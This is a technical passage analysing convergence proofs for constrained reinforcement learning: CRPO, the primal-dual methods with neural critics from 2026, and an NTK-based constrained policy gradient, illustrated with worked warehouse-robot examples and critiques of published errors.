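The proof measures how far the current policy π_t is from an optimal policy π*. Let D_t be the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D_t = E[ ln π*(a|s) − ln π_t(a|s) ],

averaged over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. It is zero when the two policies agree there. If the first policy chooses uniformly among five actions, D₀ is at most ln 5, or about 1.6.

A reward step multiplies each action's probability by exp(αQ̄). If the optimal policy's actions have a higher value than the current policy's usual actions, they gain probability and D_t falls. The further the current policy is from the optimum in reward, the more it falls:

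α(1 − γ)(J_r(π*) − J_r(π_t)) ≤ D_t − D_(t+1) + α²C + αε.

Here C accounts for the second-order effect of a finite step, and ε for the critic and regression errors. A cost step satisfies the same inequality with J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) on the left, because reducing a cost that the optimal policy keeps low also moves the policy towards the optimal one.

The next move is to add up the inequalities for all T iterations. The differences D_t − D_(t+1) cancel except for the first and the last, so they contribute no more than D₀. After dividing by α(1 − γ), the right-hand side is at most BT, where

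B = (D₀/(αT) + αC + ε)/(1 − γ).

With α = 1/√T, the first two parts of B both shrink as 1/√T.

Each cost step contributes at least η to the left-hand side, apart from estimation errors that the proof adds to ε, because CRPO takes such a step only when the cost exceeds its limit by more than η, and the optimal policy is within the limit. The reward gaps of the policies in N₀, plus η for every cost step, therefore sum to at most BT.

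Set η = 2B. If, for example, T = 10,000 and B = 0.2, then η = 0.4 and the right-hand side is 2,000. N₀ cannot be empty, because 10,000 cost steps would contribute at least 4,000. If N₀ contains 4,000 policies, the 6,000 cost steps contribute at least 2,400, so the reward gaps in N₀ must add up to −400 or less. The policies in N₀ then earn on average at least 0.1 more than the optimal policy, which is possible because they may exceed the limits slightly. If N₀ contains at least 5,000 policies, the reward gaps add up to at most 2,000, so the average gap is at most 0.4. In general, the proof shows that either N₀ contains at least half of the policies and has an average reward gap of at most 2B, or its policies earn on average at least as much reward as the optimal policy.

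The cost bound is more direct. A policy enters N₀ only if every estimated cost is at most d_i + η, so each true cost can exceed its limit d_i by at most η plus the estimation error. This holds for each policy in N₀, not just for their average. The bound does not cover the policies that the robot ran before cost steps, such as the one with 6.4 collisions in iteration 2.

This argument also gives the width term in Theorem 2. The error ε depends on the square root of the critic's mean squared error in Lemma 1. With enough TD steps, that root is of order (1 − γ)^(−1.5) m^(−1/8), and dividing by 1 − γ gives the exponent in the theorem. Xu and colleagues take the square root that is missing from the earlier PPO analysis by Liu, Cai and colleagues. Both proofs require a bounded density ratio. The CRPO argument does not use the Slater condition, since it needs only an optimal policy that meets the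 limits, even with no slack.

### A tolerance that grows with width

Theorem 2 as published has an inconsistency. It sets the tolerance η to a sum that includes a term of order m/√T, while the bound it states for the constraint violation contains 1/√T without the factor m. But a policy can enter N₀ with an estimated cost that exceeds the limit by the whole of η. If every member of N₀ does so, the output policy does too, whatever the draw. With the published tolerance, the argument therefore supports a violation bound of order

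m/√T + m^(−1/8),

leaving out the dependence on γ and logarithms.

Under the stated bound, the number of iterations T needs to grow only as m^(1/4) for the first term to match the second. For 10,000 neurons, that is about 10 iterations, times an unknown constant. Under the bound with the published tolerance, T has to grow faster than m² for the violation to vanish at all, and as m^(9/4) for the two terms to match. For 10,000 neurons, matching the terms takes about a billion iterations, times a constant, and each iteration trains a new critic for the reward and for every cost. Making the network ten times as wide requires about 178 times as many iterations. If T stays fixed, widening the network eventually makes this guarantee worse.

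Unlike the cost bound, the theorem's reward bound still holds if B has no factor of m. The case split works for any η of at least 2B, and a larger tolerance only loosens the constraint on the policies in N₀, which allows higher reward. If B does have a factor of m, both bounds must include it.

The factor probably comes from the second-order term C. The vector Δ is a full set of weights, including the starting weights of all m neurons, so its squared length is of order m. Bounding the effect of a policy step by that squared length gives αm, which is m/√T.

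This looks like a loose estimate that a better proof could avoid. The change in the policy depends on how much the exponent changes for each action, which is α times ∇f·Δ. The network's output is ∇f·W. Because Δ and W lie in the same ball of radius R and the gradient has length at most 1, ∇f·Δ differs from the output by at most 2R. The output is within R of its starting value, and none of these quantities grows with m. Neurons that switch during the step add a further error, but they are a small share of the layer in a wide network. A proof along these lines would allow a tolerance of order 1/√T plus the width term, and the violation bound would then hold as stated. With the published tolerance, however, the algorithm allows violations of order m/√T.

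### The comparison with primal-dual rates

Xu and colleagues present the violation bound as an improvement on the best primal-dual result of the time. In 2020, Ding, Zhang and colleagues analysed the primal-dual approach with function approximation in *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and obtained a violation bound that shrinks as T^(−1/4). Reducing this bound to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many iterations, compared with 100 times as many for a bound that shrinks as 1/√T.

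The slides for the same CRPO paper describe the two rates as matching, both for small problems and for function approximation. For function approximation, the rates match for the reward but not for the violation. For small problems, they match only in their dependence on T. CRPO's bound for small problems is of order √(|S||A|)/((1 − γ)^1.5 √T), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 10,000 states and 5 actions, the factor √(|S||A|) is about 224. Ding and colleagues' bound for small problems, which assumes exact gradients, does not depend on |S| or |A|.

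The slower violation rate came from the proof. In a later, longer paper, Ding and colleagues analyse the same primal-dual algorithm differently. They attribute the earlier rate to a standard online optimization technique that tracks the dual variable's drift, and they replace that technique with an argument that bounds the reward gap and the violation together. Both bounds now shrink as 1/√T, up to a function approximation error. The number of sampled runs required for accuracy ε falls from order 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴.

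CRPO therefore no longer has a better rate in T than primal-dual methods, but its theorem still covers the training of a neural critic, which the newer theorem does not. Ding and colleagues consider log-linear policies and general policies whose log-probabilities are smooth in the weights. Their bound includes an approximation error that must be measured or assumed small. CRPO's theorem derives its critic's error from the network's width, under assumptions that keep the network near its initialization.

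### The experiments and the agent they tested

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two small control problems, each with two constraints. In Cartpole, the agent earns reward for keeping a pole upright on a cart and incurs costs when the cart enters certain stretches of track or the pole leans too far. In Acrobot, the agent earns reward for swinging the tip of a two-link pendulum up to a given height and incurs costs for certain movements in prohibited directions. They used a policy network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons and a tolerance of 0.5, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds.

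The experiments used trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the policy steps. TRPO is a practical relative of the natural policy gradient that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies. The experiments compared CRPO with a primal-dual method with a tuned dual step size, and with plain TRPO, which ignores the constraints.

CRPO achieved much more reward than the primal-dual method. Its costs fell below the limits much sooner and then stayed almost exactly at them, which suggests that it used nearly all the cost the constraints allowed. The slides attribute the primal-dual method's lower reward to under-enforcement of the constraints. Under-enforcement should normally allow more reward, so this explanation fits only if the method was too strict for much of the training or was unstable. Results on two small problems are not enough to show which approach is better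 in general, and the later primal-dual analysis removes the theoretical reason to expect CRPO to satisfy constraints sooner.

The results are good evidence that the switching rule can work with an ordinary deep RL agent. They do not test Theorem 2, because the tested agent differs from the analysed one in almost every component.

| Component | Analysed agent | Tested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | one hidden layer of m neurons, with m large | two hidden layers of 128 neurons |
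| Trained weights | hidden layer only | all layers |
| Limit on the weights | ball of radius R around the start | none |
| Critic | neural TD with projection and the actor's starting weights | standard estimates for TRPO |
| Policy step | regression on the critic, step size of order 1/√T | TRPO, with a limit on the change in the policy |
| Temperature | grows at every step | fixed |
| Data | independent samples | successive steps of whole episodes |
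| Tolerance η | set by a formula in T, m and γ | 0.5 |
| Reported policy | random member of N₀ | current policy as training proceeds |

Replacing the regression step with TRPO changes little in principle, since both approximate the same natural gradient direction. Removing the ball matters more, because Lemma 1 then no longer applies to the critic. The fixed tolerance also matters, because with η = 0.5 the case split requires B to be at most 0.25, and B depends on unknown constants and on a critic error that nobody measured in these runs. The costs in the plots still followed their limits closely, but the plots cover only two tasks, and the theorem does not explain the result.

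## Primal-dual methods with deep neural critics

CRPO's neural theorem covers critics with one hidden layer, policies built on the same network, discounted costs and independent samples. Two papers from 2026 analyse a primal-dual method with deeper critics, a much broader class of policies and data from one continuous run. Both measure average reward and cost per step.

Satheesh, Barman and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic*, proved the first result in March. They bound the reward gap and the constraint violation, each averaged over the policies visited in training, by a quantity of order

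T^(−1/4) + m^(−1/4) + √ε_app + √ε_bias,

up to logarithms. T is the training budget, which equals the robot's number of steps up to logarithmic factors, and m is the critic's width. The critic approximation error ε_app is now the largest such error for any policy in the class. The policy compatibility error ε_bias measures how badly the policy's update directions fit the advantage on the states and actions that an optimal policy visits. Satheesh and colleagues published the paper in August in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

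In July, Naskar and Aggarwal improved the first term to T^(−1/2), with the same two residual errors, for problems with finitely many states and actions. If all constants are 1, T^(−1/4) falls to 0.01 at T = 100 million, and T^(−1/2) does at T = 10,000. The March version of the first paper contains no experiments and the main text of the second reports none, so the support for both algorithms comes from their proofs.

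### One round of training

The two algorithms share the same outline. For a robot with a collision limit, one round goes as follows.

1. Reset the reward critic and the cost critic to their random starting weights. Train both by TD learning while the robot follows its current policy, and return the weights to a ball of radius R after every update. Estimate the average reward and the average cost per step at the same time.
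2. Use the critics to estimate the natural policy gradient for the reward and for the cost.
3. Move the policy's weights by α times the reward direction minus λ times the cost direction.
4. Change λ by β times the estimated excess of the cost over its limit, and keep the result between 0 and 2/δ.

Each critic has L hidden layers of m neurons, a smooth activation function, a factor of 1/√m after every layer and fixed random output signs. The reset in step 1 discards the critics' learned weights from the previous round, whereas an engineer would normally continue training from them.

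The Slater margin δ is the amount by which some policy in the class stays below the limit. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per step and a crawling robot has 0.002, then δ is 0.008. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so crawling gives up at most 1 unit of reward per step, and the optimal penalty is at most 1/0.008 = 125 units per collision. The cap on λ is twice that, 250.

The proofs need the extra room to separate the violation from the reward gap. They first bound the sum of the reward gap and 2/δ times the violation. A policy that exceeds the limit by 0.001 can earn at most 0.125 more than the optimum, so its reward gap is at least −0.125. The violation adds 0.25, so the sum is at least 0.125. A small sum therefore implies a small violation, and if the sum is at most 0.05, the violation is at most 0.05 × 0.008 = 0.0004 collisions per step.

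The user has to supply δ. A user who believes the margin is 0.02 would cap λ at 100, which may be too low a penalty to enforce the limit.

### An error in the advantage estimate

The second step contains a mistake in the March version of the first paper. For a robot that takes action a in state s, pays cost c, and then takes action a′ in state s′, Satheesh and colleagues estimate the advantage as

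c − J_c + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

In an average-reward problem, however, Q(s, a) is by definition the expected value of c − J_c + Q(s′, a′), so with a perfect critic the estimate averages to zero for every action.

For example, suppose the robot brakes or turns with equal probability at a blind corner, and Q is 2 for braking and 4 for turning. The average is 3, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The formula gives 0 on average for both actions. The estimated policy gradient is therefore zero on average, and only noise and errors in the critic change the policy.

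Naskar and Aggarwal instead subtract Q(s, ā), where ā is a fresh action drawn from the policy in the same state. On average this gives the correct values, 2 − 3 = −1 for braking and 4 − 3 = +1 for turning. In their proof, Satheesh and colleagues also replace Q(s, a) with a value that depends only on the state, without saying so, and the proof therefore applies to a corrected algorithm, not the printed one. The original formula would be right for a critic that estimates the value of states instead of state-action pairs. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic in the linear version of this method.

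### A critic with frozen features and a policy without them

Ordinary neural TD multiplies the TD error by the network's gradient at its current weights. Both 2026 algorithms use the gradient at the starting weights θ₀ throughout:

new weights = old weights + step size × TD error × ∇Q(x; θ₀),

followed by the projection onto the ball. Take a single tanh neuron with input 1 whose weight has moved from 0.1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 0.99 at the old weight and 0.42 at the new one. Ordinary training would scale the next step by 0.42, but these algorithms still scale it by 0.99. In standard software, an engineer would have to keep a copy of the untrained network, compute every gradient on the copy, and apply the result to the trained network.

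The critic's total weight change is therefore a weighted sum of gradients at initialization. This algorithm uses fixed features in its updates, whereas the neural TD of Cai, Yang and colleagues uses them only in the proof. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the predictions used to compute the TD error, which still come from the actual network.

Inside the ball, updating the critic with gradients at the starting weights makes little difference, because they differ from the gradients at the current weights by only about 1/√m. The choice matters if an engineer removes the ball and hopes the theorem still roughly describes the resulting agent. An ordinary critic can then learn features, but a critic with this update still moves only along the gradient directions at its starting weights.

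Only the critic is confined to the near-initialization regime. Both theorems allow any family of policies for which the gradient of ln π is bounded and changes smoothly with the weights, and for which the Fisher matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. The policy could be a neural network whose weights move far from their starting values and whose features change completely. The theorems put no explicit condition on its width or on how far its weights move.

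This freedom moves part of the difficulty into ε_bias, which the theorems leave as an unknown constant. Unlike CRPO, the 2026 algorithms do not give the actor and the critics the same starting weights, and ε_bias includes whatever part of the advantage the policy cannot reproduce. Satheesh and colleagues call this error negligible for the networks common in deep RL, citing work by Wang, Cai and colleagues on neural policy gradients. But those proofs cover only wide two-layer networks near initialization that share their starting weights with the critic, a much narrower class.

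### Mixing time in place of a discount factor

The convergence proof for discounted TD relied on the bound E[Δ(x)²] − γE[Δ(x)Δ(x′)] ≥ (1 − γ)E[Δ(x)²], where Δ is the critic's error relative to the solution. Without a discount, γ is 1 and the right side is zero. Satheesh and colleagues use the fact that, under on-policy sampling, the left side then equals half the average of (Δ(x) − Δ(x′))². This is positive unless the error is the same wherever the robot goes, and its size depends on how quickly the robot moves between places where the errors differ.

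The mixing time measures this. It is the smallest number of steps after which, from any starting state, the distribution of the robot's state is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation (the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event). The papers take the largest mixing time over all policies. Suppose the warehouse has a quiet half and a busy half, and at each step the robot crosses to the other half with probability 0.05. If it starts in the quiet half, the distance to the long-run 50:50 split after t steps is 0.5 × 0.9^t, so the mixing time is 7 steps. If it crosses with probability 0.001, the mixing time is 347 steps.

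If the critic is too high by 1 in the busy half and too low by 1 in the quiet half, this expression is 0.1 for the first robot and 0.002 for the second. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.998, respectively, would guarantee the same amounts. Slow mixing therefore makes the critic hard to train, much as a discount factor close to 1 does.

A constant error in the critic's values is harmless because it cancels in the advantage, but it complicates the analysis. If the critic's features can represent a constant function, adding a constant to any solution gives another solution. Satheesh and colleagues therefore measure the error only in directions that do not add a constant. Naskar and Aggarwal instead assume that the features cannot represent a constant. This assumption is awkward for a very wide network, because its gradient features can typically fit any values on a finite set of distinct inputs,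 including the same value everywhere. Their proof probably does not need this assumption, since constants do not affect the policy update.

### A long run's bias at a short run's cost

Consecutive steps are not independent samples. A robot that starts in the quiet half mostly incurs quiet-half costs for a while, so a short run gives a biased estimate of the long-run average. One remedy is thinning, which keeps one sample per mixing time. With a mixing time of 347, thinning discards 346 of every 347 steps. It also requires the user to know the mixing time.

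Multilevel Monte Carlo (MLMC) avoids both problems by choosing the length of the run at random. The algorithm draws j = 1, 2, 3, ... with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... If 2^j is at most T_max, it takes 2^j steps, and the estimate is the first sample plus 2^j times the difference between the average of all 2^j samples and the average of the first half. Otherwise, it takes one sample and uses that as the estimate.

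Suppose we want to estimate the share of time that the first robot spends in the busy half. The correct answer is 0.5, and the robot starts in the quiet half. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps give average estimates of 0, 0.025, 0.070 and 0.144. With T_max = 8, the MLMC calculation is as follows.

| Draw | Probability | Steps | Mean estimate for this draw | Probability × estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
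| j = 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 × (0.025 − 0) = 0.050 | 0.025 |
| j = 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 × (0.070 − 0.025) = 0.181 | 0.045 |
| j = 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 8 × (0.144 − 0.070) = 0.591 | 0.074 |
| j ≥ 4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.144, exactly the average result of an 8-step run, because the factor 2^j cancels the probability and the differences telescope. The expected number of steps is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/8 = 3.125, since each possible length contributes one step. With T_max = 1,024, the mean estimate is 0.495, the same as for a 1,024-step run, but the estimator takes only 10.001 steps on average. Doubling T_max halves the remaining bias and adds one step to that average.

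In exchange for this saving, an MLMC estimate with T_max = 1,024 is far noisier than the average of 1,024 samples. For example, if j = 3 and a robot spends its first four steps in the quiet half and the next four in the busy half, the estimate is 4, although the share being estimated cannot exceed 1. This noise is acceptable because the critic makes many small updates, which average out noise but not bias.

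Both papers describe their algorithms as not requiring knowledge of the mixing time, because the random lengths do not depend on it. This is only partly true, because the user still has to choose a step size for the critic that depends on the mixing time. Both papers set this step size in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is a lower bound on how strongly the average update pulls the critic towards the solution. In the warehouse example, μ shrinks in proportion to the crossing probability.

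### How the projection slows the first result

Xu, Ganesh and colleagues obtained a rate of T^(−1/2) for both the reward gap and the constraint violation with a linear critic and a known mixing time. Satheesh and colleagues obtained only T^(−1/4) with a neural critic, and name the projection as the main obstacle.

The policy update is much less sensitive to noise in the critic than to bias. Both papers' bounds multiply the critic's mean squared error by the small step sizes α and β, but leave its bias unscaled. A linear critic without projection has very little bias, even after a short run, because its average update is a linear function of its average weights. The average weights therefore approach the solution exponentially fast, however noisy the individual runs are.

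Projection destroys this property. Suppose a critic has one weight, which must stay between −1 and 1, and the solution is 0.9. If noise moves the weight to 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability, the average is still 0.9. Projection cuts 1.2 to 1 and leaves 0.6 unchanged, so the average drops to 0.8. If the noise is only 0.1 in either direction, the weight never leaves the interval and the bias disappears. The bias therefore depends on how often noise pushes the weights out of the ball, which the proofs control through the mean squared error. Satheesh and colleagues bound the squared bias by the mean squared error, which falls only as 1/H after H critic updates.

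The dual update adjusts the penalty for violating the constraint. Over K rounds of training with dual step size β, it contributes an error of about β + 1/(βK), because a large β makes the penalty unstable and a small β makes it respond slowly. This error is smallest at β = 1/√K, where it is about 2/√K. An accurate penalty therefore takes many rounds, which leaves few critic updates per round (H) when the total budget T = KH is fixed.

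| Rounds K | Critic updates per round H | Error from the dual update, 2/√K | Critic bias, 1/√H | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.201 |

The best balance is to set K and H both to order √T, which makes both errors of order T^(−1/4). With a linear critic, H can be nearly constant, so K can be almost as large as T and the total error falls to about T^(−1/2).

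Both proofs also assume that the solution of the linearized critic's equation lies inside the ball, whose radius grows only as log T. Cai, Yang and colleagues did not need this assumption because they compared the critic with the stationary point of the projected algorithm, which is inside the ball by definition. Satheesh and colleagues' bound on the solution's length grows as 1/μ, so a slowly mixing robot may need a large ball for their theorem to apply.

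### Random training lengths

Naskar and Aggarwal do not break the link between bias and mean squared error. They make long critic runs cheap by applying MLMC a second time, to the number of critic updates. The shortest run has H₀ = 1 + ⌊4 ln T⌋ updates. For T = 1 million that is 56, and the longest permitted run has 56 × 2^14 = 917,504. After drawing j as before, the algorithm trains the critic for 56 × 2^j updates and combines three of its stages:

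critic after 56 updates + 2^j × (critic after 56 × 2^j updates − critic after half as many).

If 56 × 2^j exceeds T, the algorithm uses the 56-update critic alone. In practice, the three stages are separate copies with their own step sizes, all trained on the same data.

By the same telescoping argument, the combined critic has, on average, the same weights as a critic trained for 917,504 updates. Its bias is about 0.001 (1/√917,504) times a constant, but training it takes an average of 56 × 14 = 784 updates. Almost the whole budget can therefore go to policy updates, with K proportional to T, and both errors shrink as T^(−1/2).

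This combination is usually not a network inside the ball, and it is sometimes very noisy. Two critics trained for about h updates differ by roughly 1/√h, so at the highest level the correction is of order 16,384/√917,504, or about 17. The algorithm draws that level on average once in 16,384 rounds, or about 61 times in a million. The mean squared error stays logarithmic, which is harmless in the bound with a step size of 0.001. But the robot still has to run the policies that follow those 61 updates, and the theorem covers only the average over all policies.

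The logarithms also add more steps than the rate suggests. Each critic update takes 19 steps on average when T_max is a million, so a round uses about 15,000 steps for each critic and a few thousand for the policy gradient. A million rounds take about 33 billion steps. With constants of 1, the bound of 0.001 therefore holds after 33 billion steps, not a million. For the same number of steps, counted the same way, the first algorithm's bound is about 0.0065. The second algorithm's bound is still smaller by a factor of about 6, but the rates alone would suggest a factor of more than 400 at 33 billion steps.

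The shortest run also appears to be too short for the published settings. The algorithm estimates the average cost with a separate update, which multiplies the estimate's error by 1 − c_γη each time, where η is the critic's step size and c_γ is a scaling factor. The proof requires c_γ to be at least μ/2 + 1/(2μ) if the critic's gradient has length at most 1. With μ = 0.1, c_γ is at least 5.05, and η is 4.9 for a run of 56 updates, so the error grows at least about 24-fold with every update. Clipping the estimate to the known range of the cost would prevent this, and so would lengthening the shortest run to about 1,400 updates. Neither change affects the T^(−1/2) rate, but the longer run increases the critic's computation about 16-fold.

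### Comparison with earlier results

*Closing the Gap* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) and *Order-Optimal Global Convergence for Actor-Critic* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) give the closest results for neural critics without constraints. The table lists their rates as Satheesh and colleagues report them, without approximation errors or logarithmic factors. For constrained problems, the rate applies to both the reward gap and the constraint violation.

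| Analysis | Setting | Critic | Policy | Rate | Width condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaur and colleagues | discounted, unconstrained | multi-layer network | general | T^(−1/3) | wide, near initialization |
| Ganesh and colleagues | discounted, unconstrained | multi-layer network | general | T^(−1/2) | wide, near initialization |
| Xu, Ganesh and colleagues | average reward, constrained | linear | general | T^(−1/2) with known mixing time | none |
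| Satheesh and colleagues | average reward, constrained | multi-layer network | general | T^(−1/4) | m proportional to T |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | average reward, constrained | multi-layer network | general | T^(−1/2) | m proportional to T |

Satheesh and colleagues choose a critic width m proportional to T so that m^(−1/4) matches T^(−1/4). Their appendix gives another reason to scale m with T, because the critic's mean squared error there includes a term of order √T/m, which the theorem leaves out. This term is small when m is proportional to T, but it grows without limit if m stays fixed while training continues. It is probably an artefact of the proof, since Naskar and Aggarwal bound the same linearization error with only a logarithm in place of the factor T_max that produces the term. Naskar and Aggarwal still need a wide critic, because their second use of MLMC multiplies the linearization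 error along with everything else.

The comparison table in the first paper misstates two earlier results. It lists a rate of T^(−1/2) for Xu, Ganesh and colleagues when the mixing time is unknown. In that case they prove only T^(−1/2+ε), and the budget T must be at least the mixing time to the power 2/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For the robot with a mixing time of 7, a rate of T^(−0.4) requires a T of about 8 × 10^16. The table also lists the method of Gaur and colleagues as working without the mixing time. According to the paper's text, and to Naskar and Aggarwal, the method thins its samples and needs a mixing-time oracle.

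Satheesh and colleagues also mistakenly place CRPO among the early analyses "limited to tabular settings or linear function approximation", overlooking its neural theorem. Naskar and Aggarwal more accurately describe the same papers as covering "tabular and function-approximation settings". Satheesh and colleagues claim the first guarantees for constrained problems that combine general policies with multi-layer neural critics. CRPO does not contradict that narrower claim, but it proved a guarantee for constrained RL with a neural critic five years earlier.

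## Using the kernel to impose constraints during training

The theorems on CRPO and the primal-dual methods use the NTK to analyse training, but running those algorithms doesn't require computing the kernel. In *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021) compute the kernel after every episode and use it to choose the next update.

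Their constraint also differs in kind. The engineer picks certain states and prescribes how probable a certain action must be in each, instead of defining a cost function and limiting the expected cost. For example, the warehouse robot might have to brake at a blind corner with probability at least 0.95. The engineer must therefore know the right action in advance. Varga and colleagues call this a mild assumption for physical systems, whose limits people usually know.

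### From returns to changes in the policy

The method extends REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm that needs no critic. The agent completes an episode and computes the return G_k for each step k, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. It then updates its weights once:

θ_new = θ + α Σ_k G_k ∇ln π(a_k|s_k),

where α is the learning rate. The gradient of ln π is the gradient of π divided by π. If α is very small, the policy responds almost linearly to the update, so the probability of any action a in any state s changes by about

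Δπ(a|s) ≈ α Σ_k Θ((s, a), (s_k, a_k)) G_k / π(a_k|s_k).

Here Θ is the NTK of the action probabilities, so the change in the policy is the kernel times the inverse action probabilities times the returns. The formula also applies to states that the agent did not visit in the episode, because we can compute the network's gradients at any input.

This kernel changes during training no matter how wide the network is, as does the kernel of the braking probability in the earlier logistic example. Varga and colleagues therefore recompute this kernel after each episode. Their method needs the policy to be nearly linear over one update, a much weaker requirement than staying near the starting weights throughout training.

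### Solving for an artificial return

To impose a constraint, the algorithm adds the chosen state and action to the episode's data, as if the agent had been there, and gives them an artificial return. It picks the return that makes the predicted change in the policy meet the constraint.

Suppose the robot can brake or drive on, and does each with probability 0.5 everywhere. In its last episode it visited only an aisle, drove on and earned a return of 10. The kernel of the braking probability is 1 between either state and itself, and 0.5 between the aisle and the corner. The learning rate is 0.01. Driving on and braking have opposite gradients, so the aisle step changes the braking probability at the corner by

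0.01 × (−0.5) × 10/0.5 = −0.1.

Without a constraint, the robot's probability of braking at the corner would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, although it never visited the corner. If the engineer requires a probability of 0.95, the total change has to be +0.45, so the artificial step has to contribute +0.55. An artificial return G_s for braking at the corner contributes 0.01 × 1 × G_s/0.5 = 0.02 G_s, so G_s has to be 27.5.

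With several constrained states, the artificial returns affect one another through the kernel, so the algorithm solves a system of linear equations with one unknown return per constraint. For inequality constraints, it solves a quadratic program to find the returns with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy every constraint. If the engineer required a probability of exactly 0.35 at the corner, the artificial return would be −2.5, which would push the probability down from 0.4. If the engineer required at least 0.35, the artificial return would be zero, and the robot would learn from its experience alone.

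Varga and colleagues say that the linear system has a unique solution because it has as many equations as unknowns. A unique solution also requires the kernel matrix to be invertible, and conflicting constraints can make it nearly non-invertible. Suppose one corner needs a change of +0.1 and another a change of −0.1. If the kernel between them is zero, returns of 5 and −5 produce these changes. If the corners are so similar that the kernel is 0.99, the returns have to be 500 and −500. Varga and colleagues warn that conflicting constraints can make the problem unsolvable, and suggest allowing small violations in that case.

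### Large returns and small learning rates

The artificial return of 27.5 meets the constraint only according to the linear prediction. Suppose the network is so wide that its output before the softmax is exactly linear in its weights. The braking probability is still a logistic function of that output, so when the update raises the output at the corner from 0 to 1.8, the probability rises to 0.86, not the predicted 0.95. The prediction is too high because it uses the logistic curve's slope at a probability of 0.5, and the curve flattens above that point.

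Varga and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction can differ from the real change when returns are large, and that large returns may destabilize training. To keep the prediction accurate, they use a very small learning rate, an approach they call lazy learning. This works for the part of the update that comes from the robot's experience. *Controlled Descent Training* (Andersson, Varga and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error of such a linear prediction, and the bound grows with the squared distance the weights move, as in the earlier two-layer example. Dividing the learning rate α by 10 therefore divides the bound by 100 and the predicted change by 10, so the bound on the relative error falls by a factor of 10. But the robot then needs about ten times as many episodes to learn the same amount.

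A smaller learning rate doesn't make the constraint step more accurate, because the artificial return has to grow to compensate. The table repeats the example with three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Artificial return | Change in aisle braking predicted from experience | Change in aisle braking predicted from the artificial step | Predicted braking at the corner | Actual braking at the corner |
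|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.5 | −0.2 | +0.275 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 230 | −0.02 | +0.23 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 2,255 | −0.002 | +0.226 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The actual result at the corner is the same at every learning rate, because the constraint always requires the same change in the policy. In the aisle, the artificial step outweighs the robot's experience, by a factor of more than 100 at the smallest rate. The robot earned its reward there by driving on, but it becomes more likely to brake. Varga and colleagues describe the same effect early in training, when the collected data matter little compared with the constraints.

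The published equation for the artificial returns omits the learning rate α, though the weight update includes it. If the equation were implemented as written, with α = 0.0001, each update would close only one ten-thousandth of the gap to the constraint. Varga and colleagues report that the agent meets the constraints within two or three episodes, so their code presumably accounts for α.

That speed makes sense if the algorithm recomputes the kernel after each update and solves for the remaining gap. If it also cancels the effect of each new episode on the corner, the braking probability in the example goes from 0.50 to 0.86, 0.93, 0.947 and 0.950. This is Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a curve with its tangent.

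Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point. If the robot initially brakes at the corner with probability 0.05, the curve is so flat there that the first update overshoots to about 0.9999999. This satisfies an inequality constraint but makes the policy almost deterministic. With an equality constraint of 0.95, the next step would be to lower the network's output by about 450,000. The method therefore works better when the policy starts near 50:50, as randomly initialized policies often do.

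A smaller change per episode would make the constraint step more accurate. For example, a target of 0.55 from a start of 0.50 produces 0.5498. But at 0.05 per episode, the robot needs at least nine episodes to reach 0.95, and it brakes too rarely in the meantime. Repeating the correction several times between episodes might work better. The artificial steps require no new experience, so the engineer could check the probability at the corner before the robot moves again.

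A small learning rate also doesn't keep the agent near its starting weights, because it limits only the distance per update, and the agent can make thousands of updates. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach defined laziness over the whole path of training, so an agent can learn slowly in Varga and colleagues' sense and still change its features completely.

### Cartpole and Lunar Lander

Varga and colleagues tested the method on two simulated control tasks, using a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU neurons and a learning rate of 0.0001. They chose the large width to match the assumptions of Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler.

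In their version of Cartpole, an episode lasts up to 200 steps, and the agent passes if it averages at least 195 over 100 episodes. They constrained 18 states: nine cart positions, each with the pole leaning left or right. In each state, the agent had to push the cart towards the side the pole leaned, with probability at least 0.95. (One row of their table reverses the inequality, probably by mistake.) The agent passed after five training episodes, whereas the same agent without constraints needed 1,157.

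The added information helps a great deal in this comparison, but we can't tell how much the kernel contributes, because pushing towards the side the pole leans to is already most of the solution. A fairer baseline would first train the network on the same 18 states and actions by ordinary supervised learning, then continue with REINFORCE.

Lunar Lander is a harder task, in which an agent with eight inputs and four actions must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. Varga and colleagues set 11 constraints, such as firing the main engine when the craft descends fast near the ground and firing a side engine when it tilts. An average score of 200 over 100 episodes counts as a pass. The first version of *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2021, reports an average of around 100 after 200 training episodes, and the revised version of January 2022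 reports just below 200 after 500. Double deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm without constraints, learned about ten times more slowly but ended with slightly higher scores. With the constraints, scores varied less between random seeds than is usual for such benchmarks.

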